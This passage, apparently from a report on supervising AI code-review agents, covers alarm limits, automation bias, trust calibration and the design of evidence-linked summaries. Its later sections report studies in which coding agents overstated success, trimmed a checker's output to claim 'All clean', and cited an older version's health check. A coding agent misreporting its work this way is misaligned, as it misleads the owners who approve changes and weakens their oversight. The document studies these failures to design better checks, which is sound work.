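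AI code reviewers usually grade severity instead. A "critical" label shows how bad a problem would be if it were real, but not how likely it is to be real. The double refund could be critical and have a 28% chance of being real, while a misspelled message could be trivial and certain. If an interface combines severity and likelihood into one coloured marker, the owner can't tell whether to investigate the problem or just fix it.

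Labels may also help keep one unreliable reviewer from damaging trust in the others. In *System-Wide versus Component-Specific Trust Using Multiple Aids* (Keller and Rice, 2010), people did a simulated flight task with several automated aids that differed in reliability. They tended to treat the aids as one system, so they responded to a perfectly reliable aid much as they did to an unreliable one. If owners do the same, false alarms from a documentation reviewer could make them ignore the security reviewer.

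Participants in Wiczorek and colleagues' study treated different levels of alert from one system differently, but they had practised with each level and knew how often it was right. An interface could give owners similar information by showing each reviewer's record next to its finding, for example that 11 of its last 18 security warnings were real.

### Which findings to show

A simple rule for choosing what to show compares the cost of showing a finding with the cost of hiding it. Let p be the chance that the finding is true, L the loss the owner could prevent by acting on it now, and c the cost of the attention it takes. Hiding it costs p × L on average, and showing it costs c, so the interface should show it when

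p × L > c

Suppose a double refund would cost the shop $2,000 and the owner's ten minutes are worth $17. A warning about the refund is worth showing if it has more than about a 1% chance of being true. In the earlier example, two other reviewers had looked and found nothing, but the estimated chance was still 9%, which makes the expected loss $180. A warning about a confusing variable name that will cost $10 to fix later isn't worth showing, even if the reviewer is certain.

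The rule assumes that the owner checks everything on the screen and that one finding doesn't affect how carefully they check the others. Both assumptions fail when the list gets long. Suppose the owner has an 80% chance of properly checking each finding, and one more finding would lower that to 75% for all of them. Let a and b be the chances before and after, S the total expected loss from the findings already listed, and v the expected loss from the new one. The new finding is worth adding only if

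b × v > c + (a − b) × S

The left side is the loss that showing the new finding would prevent. The right side is the attention it takes plus the protection lost because the owner checks the other findings less carefully. For example, the listed findings might have a total expected loss of $1,000, while the new one has an expected loss of $40 and costs $5 to read. The interface should leave the new finding off the main list, because showing it would prevent only $30 of losses on average and would cost $5 in attention and $50 in problems missed elsewhere. The simple rule would include it because $40 is more than $5.

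The clinicians' reminders show how quickly this can happen. Suppose each extra reminder really did cut the chance of accepting each one by 30%. Going from one reminder to two would then raise the total number accepted by 40%, and a third would add a little more. A fourth would reduce the total, because the clinician would accept fewer of the first three. The median clinician in the study received 3.2 reminders per visit. Three isn't a general limit, because the calculation treats an association as a cause and all reminders as equally important, but a longer list can lead to fewer useful actions.

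The simple rule also lets through too many warnings about unlikely disasters. A one-in-1,000 chance of losing $100,000 is an expected loss of $100, so a warning about it passes easily. A reviewer can imagine 50 such risks in one change, and all would pass, but checking them would take more than eight hours. When time is short, checking one finding can keep the owner from checking a more useful one, so the interface should rank findings by expected loss prevented per minute of checking. Cloudflare's instruction to leave out theoretical risks is a cruder way to deal with the same problem.

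All of this requires reasonable estimates of p. A team can start with the share of past findings of each kind that turned out to be true. Developers' responses to findings are easier to collect, and *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* found that small models can predict rejections with moderate success. But a filter trained on those responses would also hide true warnings that developers habitually dismiss, so someone has to check a sample of what it removes.

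### Alarm limits in industry

Operators at refineries and power stations have struggled with too many alarms for decades, and industry guidelines include numerical limits. EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of companies that use industrial equipment, rates an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes per operator as very likely to be acceptable in steady operation, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, similarly lists about 150 alarms a day as acceptable and 300 as the most an operator can manage. It classifies more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood.

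By comparison, Manzey and colleagues' 10% group received about 25 alarms every ten minutes, so their experiments show how people behave with far more alarms than either document recommends.

These limits don't translate directly into a number of findings per review, because a plant operator has to respond before the process goes wrong, while a code change can usually wait. ISA-18.2's definition of an alarm is easier to apply to code review, because it covers only conditions that require a timely response. By that standard, a comment that needs no action before the merge belongs outside the list of warnings.

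An owner's available time can limit how many warnings they can use. An owner with ten minutes who needs three minutes to check each finding can check three. On average, three checks will reveal about 0.8 real problems if 27% of the findings are true, and about two if 65% are true. An interface that shows an estimated checking time beside each finding would let the owner see when a change needs more than ten minutes, or a second person.

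## Why do people approve what a dashboard shows without checking it?

When a review dashboard shows no warnings, an owner with ten minutes to review a change can approve it in one click. Approving is usually the right decision, which makes it easy to stop checking the evidence.

### Complacency and automation bias

*Automation complacency* means monitoring an automated system less closely than its reliability warrants, and missing faults as a result. *Automation bias* means treating a system's output as a substitute for finding and weighing evidence. This bias can cause an error of omission, as when an owner merges the refund change because no reviewer mentioned double payments. It can also cause an error of commission, as when the owner approves the change because the coordinator recommends it, even though a test log shows two payments.

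Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review of experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices.

People check an automated system less when it is consistently reliable. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people did two manual tasks while an automated system monitored engine gauges. They noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it varied. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they noticed nearly all of the failures.

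People check less when a check saves less than their time is worth. Suppose one in 50 changes that pass automated review has a defect that would cost $2,000, and a ten-minute check catches half of these defects. Each check saves $20 on average, slightly more than the $17 that the owner's time costs. If the reviewers improve until only one passed change in 200 is defective, a check saves $5 and is no longer worth the time. If spending those ten minutes would delay urgent work and cost $34, a check isn't worthwhile even at the original defect rate.

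Checking less can be sensible, but it makes it harder to notice when the system gets worse. If one change in 200 has a defect, an owner who checks a fifth of the changes finds one defect in every 2,000 changes and misses the other nine. If a model update then makes defects five times as common, the owner finds one in every 400 changes. At 20 changes a day, the owner would take about a month, on average, to find the first defect after the update.

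### Trust that matches the system

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance, by contrast, is a behaviour, so an owner may distrust a reviewer and still follow it because there is no time to do anything else.

Trust is well *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's abilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Lee and See give the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty as one example of overtrust. The crew did not intervene when the ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

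Trust can be right on average and still lead to bad decisions. Suppose AI reviewers catch 90% of the defects in small changes and 50% of those in large ones. An owner who assumes 70% for both will check small changes too much and large ones too little. Lee and See call this poor *resolution*, because trust varies less than the system's ability does. They also say trust has *functional specificity* if the owner judges each part of the system separately, and *temporal specificity* if it changes when the system's ability does, for example when the security reviewer times out.

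A single green tick hides which reviewers finished, what they examined, and how often they have missed defects in changes of a similar size. An interface could show this information instead.

Choosing sceptical owners may not solve the problem. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53.4% of an automated system's failures, while the others detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system's performance.

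### What developers check when they supervise agents

Developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 gave two reasons why an agent's code is hard to check. First, developers are less familiar with code they didn't write. One who wanted to make a very small change, such as a different font size, spent "quite a bit of time" understanding the code because an agent had written it. Second, an agent asked to fix one problem may change other parts of the code, so developers felt they had to reread all of it after every correction.

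Besides trusting test results, developers took three other shortcuts. They checked the agent's plan and assumed it had followed the plan, skimmed its output and summaries for anything odd, and deferred to it when they didn't know the subject. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their reports were similar, although different models often make the same mistakes.

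Some developers were more careful when more was at stake. One read and approved every line of production code, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked for the same company, and most gave agents fairly small tasks, so the interviews can't show how common each habit is.

An interface could make repeat reviews easier by showing what has changed since the owner last looked and marking any edits outside the requested fix. This would not help an owner who never understood the first version.

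People who supervise an agent also approve actions while it works, such as running a command or opening a file, and some of these actions never appear in the finished code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and found that those who reviewed code carefully were not necessarily careful about actions. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not significant.

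The share who often did this ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to look less closely when an agent asked for permission, and they did not compensate with more safeguards. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what agents did.

Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of these developers, 70% often did so for some type of action, compared with 43% of those who hadn't heard of one. The association remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavier users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

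The survey relies on developers' own accounts. Approving a familiar, harmless action without close review can be reasonable, but approving code without fully understanding it is harder to excuse. Half the developers agreed that they sometimes did this because rewriting the code would take too long. Most also found supervision tiring. Although 83% said agents reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

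Developers who inspected the line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve four types of action without a close look, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that these developers had something concrete to check. They recommend showing people which files or resources an action will affect before asking them to approve it.

### Automatic approval and check-ins at milestones

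Many users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of Claude Code usage, found that new users auto-approved all the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from approving each step to watching for problems, which could be a better use of attention. The figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

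A common compromise is for the agent to stop at important points. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents about supervision. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The most common worry, shared by 13 of the 21, was subtle bugs that pass review. In the larger survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% wanted an agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

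Shukla and colleagues built a coding agent, also called Hedwig, that learns when to ask for approval. Approvals make it less likely to stop for similar actions, and rejections make it more likely. In a small test with a simulated cautious developer, it stopped for all four actions that an AI judge thought needed approval, and for two that didn't. Claude Code, which was given the same preferences in written rules, stopped for two of the four.

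An approval shows only that somebody clicked the button. If a tired owner approves 20 actions without reading them, a system that learns from approvals could learn to ask less often. Hedwig partly guards against this with fixed rules that approvals can't loosen, and it tries to record how carefully the developer reviews changes.

### Making people think before they accept advice

*Cognitive forcing* means designing an interface so that people have to think before they can accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions, in which people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it.

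The analysis covered 199 people recruited online. For each pictured meal, they chose an ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates and picked a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace in 75% of cases. People in the comparison groups either saw the AI's suggestion immediately with an explanation or had no AI help.

| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing |
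|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that cognitive forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, apparently because people also rejected more good advice.

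If those effects stayed the same, cognitive forcing would reduce the number of correct decisions whenever the AI was right more than about 80% of the time. It could still be worthwhile if accepting a bad change did much more harm than rejecting a good one, as is often the case with security. This is a reason to use it on selected changes, and Buçinca and colleagues likewise suggest reserving it for cases where it is likely to improve the decision.

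The three versions did not differ significantly, so the study doesn't show that judging first is better than waiting. People rated the systems with cognitive forcing as more complex. The benefit was clearest among people who enjoy demanding mental work, whose overreliance fell from 77% to 57%. Among the others, it fell from 50% to 37%, but that change was not significant.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They were especially ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

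Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested two exercises meant to reduce overreliance on AI. In their experiment, 214 people used an AI that produced a plan and a draft for each writing task. Before reviewing the draft, some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Doing both exercises did not help further and may have done harm.

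People still thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a team that chose between these prompts by asking its users would probably have picked the less effective one. Before seeing the verdict on the refund change, an owner might have to name one thing the code assumes. The answer "Each request arrives only once" would lead the owner directly to the possible defect.

### Showing reasoning and confidence

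Another approach is to show more of what an agent is doing. The *situation awareness-based transparency model*, which Chen and colleagues (2014) developed for military robots and other agents, divides this information into three levels. The first covers the agent's goals and current actions, the second its reasoning, and the third its predictions and their uncertainty. For the refund change, the dashboard could show that the security agent is checking repeated requests, that it found no record of earlier payments, and that it predicts a second payment but hasn't run the code.

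In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues (2016), people who directed unmanned vehicles with an agent's help made better decisions and trusted the agent more when they saw more of these levels, and their workload did not increase. They had to choose between two plans that the agent proposed, so the extra information was directly relevant to their decision.

Coding agents produce long explanations, but most of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues never deliberately looked at an agent's reasoning while the agent was working, and those who did mostly skimmed it. An agent's account of its reasoning is also only its own report, which may be wrong. One developer estimated that his agent was confidently wrong about its reasons 10% of the time. A display based on such accounts can make a wrong result look well supported.

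Explanations help most when they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. This is another reason to give the owner a test to run instead of a written argument.

Showing a confidence level takes little space, but its benefits are uncertain. In *To Trust or to Think*, one group saw the AI's explanation, along with its confidence whenever that was low. Their performance did not differ significantly from that of people who saw only the explanation. A confidence level is also useful only if it matches how often the findings are true. If findings marked 90% certain are true only 60% of the time, the figure encourages people to trust them too much.

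### Required and rotating checks

To help people stay alert, a team can periodically have them do the work themselves. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes intermittently returning control to the operator as a well-established way to prevent complacency. Most of the evidence for this comes from simulated monitoring tasks, where taking over for a few minutes is simple.

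For code review, the equivalent might be to have an owner review one in 20 approved changes, chosen at random, before seeing any AI results. An owner who handles 20 changes a day would do one such review daily, which would take about half an hour. Rotating these reviews among owners would spread the work and keep more of them in practice.

These checks also provide some evidence about defects that the AI reviewers miss, but that evidence builds up slowly. If 60 random checks, which take 30 hours, find no serious defects, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of approved changes contain a serious defect that such a check would catch. That isn't enough to tell whether the rate is one in 50 or one in 200.

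Adding a confirmation box to every change would take less effort, but people could end up clicking through it without reading. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were somewhat more likely to say that they approved code they didn't fully understand. The survey can't show which caused which, but it is a reason to require only a few checks, each with a real question to answer.

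### When adding a person makes decisions worse

Even a careful owner may not improve on the AI's decisions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks.

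People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with. When the AI was better, adding a person tended to make results worse, presumably because people overruled good advice as well as bad. Showing explanations or confidence levels made no significant difference.

The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they don't cover today's coding agents. If the pattern holds, an owner should spend less time second-guessing the reviewers on facts they can establish more accurately than the owner, and more time on questions where the owner has information the reviewers lack. In the refund example, the owner may know that the accounts department reverses duplicate payments every evening, or that it stopped doing so last month.

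### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An ordinary code-review tool would usually fall outside this category. Providers must design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate to the system, the people responsible must be able to:

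- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

The Act originally set these duties to begin on August 2, 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys.

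Article 14 does not prescribe a particular display, and a provider could try to meet the duty on automation bias with a notice telling people not to rely on the system too much. The survey of developers gives little reason to expect such a notice to work, since those who knew about incidents were less careful when approving actions. The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. With some exceptions, at least two qualified people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

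## Can a person decide from a summary without reading the work itself?

The EU's rule on face matching assumes that people can judge the evidence for themselves. An owner with ten minutes can't do that for a large code change, so the decision usually depends on a summary. Developers disagree about whether relying on one is acceptable. Some have stopped reading code and judge only the evidence about it. Others think whoever is responsible for a change must still read at least part of it.

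### The case for not reading the code

In *My Robot Army*, Bronsdon (2026) describes how he works without reading code. He defines the task and its limits, and an agent makes the change and runs the automated checks. Models from other families then review the change. A lead model verifies their findings, reruns everything on the exact final version and decides whether the change is ready to merge. Bronsdon deals only with exceptions and questions that need his judgement. He thinks reading the code would slow down both him and his agents, but he makes an exception for critical infrastructure and code that could endanger lives.

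A team at the software company StrongDM has a rule that "Code must not be reviewed by humans" (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). Its agents write and test code until it meets the specifications and scenarios they work from.

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that human review of agent-written code provides little assurance, because reviewers just approve code that looks plausible and passes its tests when a thorough check takes too much effort. He adds that people can't keep up with the volume. He would let agents approve routine changes and reserve human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

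Monperrus's point about careless approval fits what developers say about their own habits, but it applies to summaries too. Someone who misses an error because the code looks right won't find it in a summary that omits the code, unless the summary contains better evidence. He presents no new experiment and relies partly on agents' high scores on SWE-bench, whose official tests accept many wrong patches. His main safeguard against missed defects is to require several agents to agree, which helps less when they make the same mistakes.

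### The case for reading at least part of it

LLVM, an open-source compiler project, requires contributors to read and review all AI-generated code before asking anyone else to review it, and to be able to answer questions about it. One reason is fairness, since submitting unread code leaves the checking to maintainers who have little time. The policy also recognises other kinds of evidence. One of its examples of a good contribution included a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks compiler optimisations mathematically.

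Another reason to read the work is to understand the system. An owner who reads only a summary of one change, even an accurate one, can be less able to judge the next. The technical publisher O'Reilly warns that a team that keeps shipping code faster than it understands it will eventually be unable to make safe decisions about architecture. The programming site threedots.tech points out that people who receive code from an agent have to rebuild the context they would have had from writing it by hand, and can easily miss bugs.

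Another objection, which Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues, is that existing legal frameworks assume somebody looked at the work. At StrongDM, no person reviewed the code, wrote the test that validated it or built the replica system used for testing.

Requiring people to read code doesn't guarantee that they understand it. Inc. Russia reports that in a 2026 LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and team leads in the United States and Europe, 82% said people still manually checked most or all AI-written code. Yet 58% said they understood only its general intent, and another 11% mainly checked that it ran and passed the automated tests.

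Some developers take a middle position. Danjou writes in *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee* that he no longer reads changes line by line, but he does read the automated checks. He also makes a final pass for things the company knows but never wrote down, such as a customer who left because of an earlier version of the feature.

In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) argues that a person must own the decision to ship each change but needn't read every line. How much they can leave unread depends on how hard it is to check unread work and to undo a failure that the checks miss. Osmani discloses helping to build an AI coding tool.

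Osmani and Monperrus draw different conclusions from the same 2013 research at Microsoft, in which only 14% of 570 review comments concerned defects. Monperrus takes it as a sign that people aren't especially good at finding bugs. Osmani concludes that most of the value of review comes from sharing knowledge and suggesting better approaches, so a machine that finds bugs replaces only part of what review does.

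He also cites an Anthropic analysis of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. People had let all of these bugs through, and the analysis estimated that automated review would have caught about a third of them.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Bronsdon would still read the most dangerous code, and LLVM values a machine-checked proof. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether the evidence an owner sees is accurate and strong enough to decide on.

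### How often agents misreport their work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked agents' reports against records of what the agents had done. The reports came from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one *unfaithful* claim, meaning one that was false or went beyond what the records supported. Fifty-seven contained three or more.

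Yang and colleagues separately studied 339 claims that agents admitted were inaccurate or unsupported after a user challenged them. The most common problem was overstated success, at 69.3%. Agents also misreported what they had observed (13.3%), gave faulty technical explanations (12.4%) and credited evidence to the wrong source, object or version (8.3%). Some claims had more than one problem. Errors that users never notice may follow a different pattern.

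The agents had usually done real work. One merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the result to the wrong place, so the pull request the user cared about hadn't changed. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check was for an older version. A third tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally, but it froze on the user's next attempt.

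Reports that combine accurate details with a wrong conclusion are hard to judge because the details make the conclusion more believable. An owner who sees 225 passing tests has good reason to believe a report that says "Done". Dealing with an error after it was challenged took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity.

Yang and colleagues built a detector, FaithDetector, that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the records:

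1. It receives the complete report and the record of the work that came before it, but not the user's later complaints.
2. It picks out the claims that it can check.
3. It looks for the relevant actions and results in the record. The known types of error guide this step, so for a claim of completion it checks whether the evidence covers everything the agent said was complete.
4. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives the evidence and its reasons.

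In one case, an agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls. The detector found that the code used a "Load more" button instead.

FaithDetector's macro-F1 score was 93.06%. The same model scored 80.42% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Macro-F1 combines the accuracy of the detector's labels with the share of cases it finds, separately for faithful and unfaithful claims, and averages the two results.

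The published rates imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims in this test, or one in five, were unfaithful. FaithDetector flagged about 420 of them, missed about 60 and wrongly flagged about 40 faithful claims. If an owner followed up every flag, at most about 15% of the reports would still contain an undetected unfaithful claim.

That would be a large improvement, but a faithful report can still describe bad code. The detector checks whether the records support a claim, and the records may not include the test that would have exposed a defect. The sample also came from developers who chose to publish their logs from public projects, so the rates may differ inside companies.

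### Summaries that lose their qualifications

A model can make an accurate report misleading by shortening it. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) examines how chatbots leave out qualifiers and make broader claims than the papers they summarize. It compares chatbot summaries with the original texts and with summaries by medical experts.

Some of the caution may already be missing from the text the model reads. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a model interpreted a paper's main result as stronger after reading the abstract than after reading the discussion section. The study covered one model and a small set of journals from one publisher.

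A coordinator that reads only reviewers' conclusions could make the same mistake. Suppose the correctness agent writes, "Repeated refund requests appear safe, but I couldn't run the payment system." The coordinator might shorten this to "Repeated requests are safe", and the owner would think somebody had tested it. Neither study covered code review, so it is unclear how often this happens in that setting. A coordinator can reduce the risk by working from the full findings and copying their caveats word for word.

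### Testimony, structured evidence and grounded evidence

A summary can be easier to judge if it shows where each claim came from. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, distinguish three kinds of evidence:

- *Testimony* is the agent's own text, including its summary and the test output in its work log.
- *Structured evidence* is material that the review system has selected and organised but not independently checked, such as a list of requirements the change may have missed.
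- *Grounded evidence* comes from a check that the review system ran itself, such as a test.

Test output counts as testimony when the agent ran the test, because the agent chose what to run and what to show. In Yang and colleagues' study, one agent cut a code checker's output to a single line that gave the number of files checked and ended with "No fixes applied". The agent then reported "All clean". The line was real, but it showed only that the check had run. A later check found a formatting error.

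A bug fix in the web framework Django shows why grounded evidence matters. An agent was asked to make one kind of database query reject any value other than True or False. It added a condition that the value must be in the pair (True, False), along with a test. The change was in the right place and looked complete. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the new code still accepted 1 and failed the official test. Many people who read that line would miss the problem, and a summary of the change would probably hide it, but trying the value 1 reveals it.

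Guo and colleagues tested how well AI reviewers judge such changes. They collected 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix real problems in Python projects. Official tests, hidden from both the agent and the reviewers, showed that 101 attempts were defective. In 76 of these, the agent had left out something necessary. Six models, all smaller or older than GPT-5.4, then accepted each attempt, rejected it or marked it as uncertain.

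Reviewers did badly with only the code change. In a preliminary set, the smallest reviewer accepted all nine attempts that were missing something necessary. GPT-4.1 caught only 27% of defects. A code change shows what the agent altered, so omissions are easy to overlook. The full work log didn't solve the problem. With it, one reviewer caught only 17% of the omissions, and none of the six achieved its best balance between catching defects and accepting good work.

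Organised but unchecked evidence made reviewers reject more of everything. They improved only when they received the results of the official tests. The table shows the share of defective and acceptable attempts that each reviewer rejected in the main set of 122:

| Reviewer | Unchecked evidence: defective / acceptable | Official test results: defective / acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 70% / 75% | 98% / 0% |
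| Qwen-2.5 32B | 69% / 66% | 96% / 9% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 43% / 44% | 91% / 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% / 41% | 100% / 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% / 19% | 90% / 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% / 62% | 100% / 0% |

With unchecked evidence, the reviewers could hardly tell acceptable attempts from defective ones, and two of them rejected a larger share of the acceptable attempts. With official results, all six caught more defects, and five also rejected fewer acceptable attempts. The sixth, Qwen-2.5 72B, still rejected almost half of the acceptable attempts.

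This result is less surprising than it looks because the official tests also determined which attempts counted as defective, so the reviewers had effectively been given the answer. The experiment shows that a weak reviewer can use decisive evidence when it exists, but it does not show that such evidence is usually available.

In the cases Guo and colleagues examined where AI reviewers wrongly rejected good work, the reviewers said it had failed an official test, even though the evidence they had been given showed a pass. An interface should therefore take test results directly from the testing tool instead of from a model's account of them.

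A new change has no hidden official test, so Guo and colleagues had a model write tests, and kept a test only if it failed on the old code because the requested behaviour was missing. They combined these tests with static checks and a small AI reviewer for the cases that remained. The system caught 76% of defects but rejected 66% of acceptable attempts.

Rejecting an attempt when a generated test failed on the new code was right 82% of the time, but accepting one when the test passed was right only 30% of the time. About 30% of all attempts that changed any code were acceptable, so a pass was almost no evidence that an attempt was acceptable. The main obstacle is writing reliable checks without access to official tests.

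All the reviewers in this study were models. A person might know how Python treats the number 1, or might approve the change without thinking, so the percentages don't predict how owners would do.

### Using the agent's work log as a source of questions

A coding agent's account of its work can still be useful for deciding what to check. Luo and colleagues gave reviewing agents the coding agent's work log. They describe a change to cattrs, a Python library that converts data from one form to another and lets developers register their own conversion rules. The coding agent wrote in its log that a new feature would keep using those rules.

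A reviewing agent tested that statement. It registered a rule that always produced the number 999, then ran the new feature, which returned 1 because it had ignored the rule. The agent got the idea for the test from the log, but it had to run the test to show that the statement was wrong.

Giving reviewers the whole log raised the share of expected comments they made only slightly, from 23.0% to 25.9%, and the share rose in only four of the six combinations of coding agent and review tool. One likely reason is that the reviewers opened only about 10% of the log's text. The share was 29.0% when they received just the messages without the tool output.

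The best result, 30.4%, came from what Luo and colleagues call an evidence-linked map. Before looking at the code, a model turned the log into a short list of facts and questions, each linked to the event it came from. Each priority question also included a place in the code, a case that might break it and a check to run. With the map, reviewers made 40.4% of the 51 comments that explained why a change had failed its official tests, compared with 22.9% without the log.

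But in every combination, reviewers without the log made some expected comments that reviewers with the map missed. In one, 58 comments appeared only with the map and 28 appeared only without it. A good summary can direct a reviewer to important problems but leave others unexamined.

### Do people find more errors when they can step through the evidence?

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked 125 university students to check AI-written solutions to school maths problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats, and nine of the ten contained an error.

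| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Found the wrong step | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text in steps, with highlights | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code-like steps | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram of linked steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats were significantly better than plain text, but did not differ significantly from each other. The differences in time were not significant. The formats presented the same reasoning, so the gains came from how people could see and move through it. Each interactive format combined several features, including a summary of the problem and matching colours for the same quantity, so the experiment can't show which features helped.

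A bigger limitation is that 90% of the solutions were wrong, so someone who marked every solution wrong would have scored higher than the average in any group. The experiment therefore shows little about whether these formats help people recognise correct work, which makes up most of what an owner sees. The figures for finding the wrong step are more convincing, because a student couldn't find it just by assuming that every solution was wrong. The solutions also had only four to seven steps, far fewer than a typical agent's log.

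### Linking claims to evidence

An interface can make unfaithful claims easier to catch by linking each claim to the exact lines, test or log entry behind it. Yang and colleagues recommend that an agent claiming success also state the version the claim applies to, the conditions of the check and anything still unverified. In their rewritten report on the frozen plugin, the agent claims only that the plugin started in 19 milliseconds with a stand-in for the real program, and adds that nobody has yet checked it with the real one. Yang and colleagues haven't yet tested whether such reports improve people's decisions.

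The link has to point to a fixed version of the code, because an edit can shift line numbers and invalidate test results. A program can compare the version in the evidence with the version awaiting approval and warn the owner if they differ. This check would have caught the report that cited an older version's health check as evidence for a new fix.

A program can also check quotations by searching the named file or log for the words a reviewer quotes and marking the claim if they aren't there. This takes very little compute and catches invented quotations, but it can't show whether a quotation supports the claim. "No fixes applied" would pass, because those words were in the output. The link therefore needs to open the command and its complete output as well as the quoted line.

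These mechanical checks would catch only a minority of the problems that Yang and colleagues found. Only 3.5% of the disputed claims credited evidence to the wrong version. Most of the others overstated success, and finding those requires someone or something to compare what the agent promised with what it checked.

### Showing what is missing

A summary that goes through the changed code part by part will tend to miss whatever the agent left out. A better summary starts from the original request and lists each requirement, the evidence that the change meets it, and any requirement nobody has checked.

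Guo and colleagues removed one necessary piece of logic from each of 15 correct patches and tested whether AI reviewers caught the omission. Telling the reviewers what was missing raised GPT-4.1's catch rate from 53% to 100% and the smallest model's from 7% to 100%. But the researchers knew what was missing because they had removed it. Models that had to guess what might be missing also raised false alarms, so an interface should label such guesses as unchecked questions, not findings.

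For the refund change, the first screen might include these entries:

| What the owner sees first | Kind of evidence | What opens on a click |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 refund tests pass on the final version. None sends the same request twice. | Grounded | The tests, the command and the full output |
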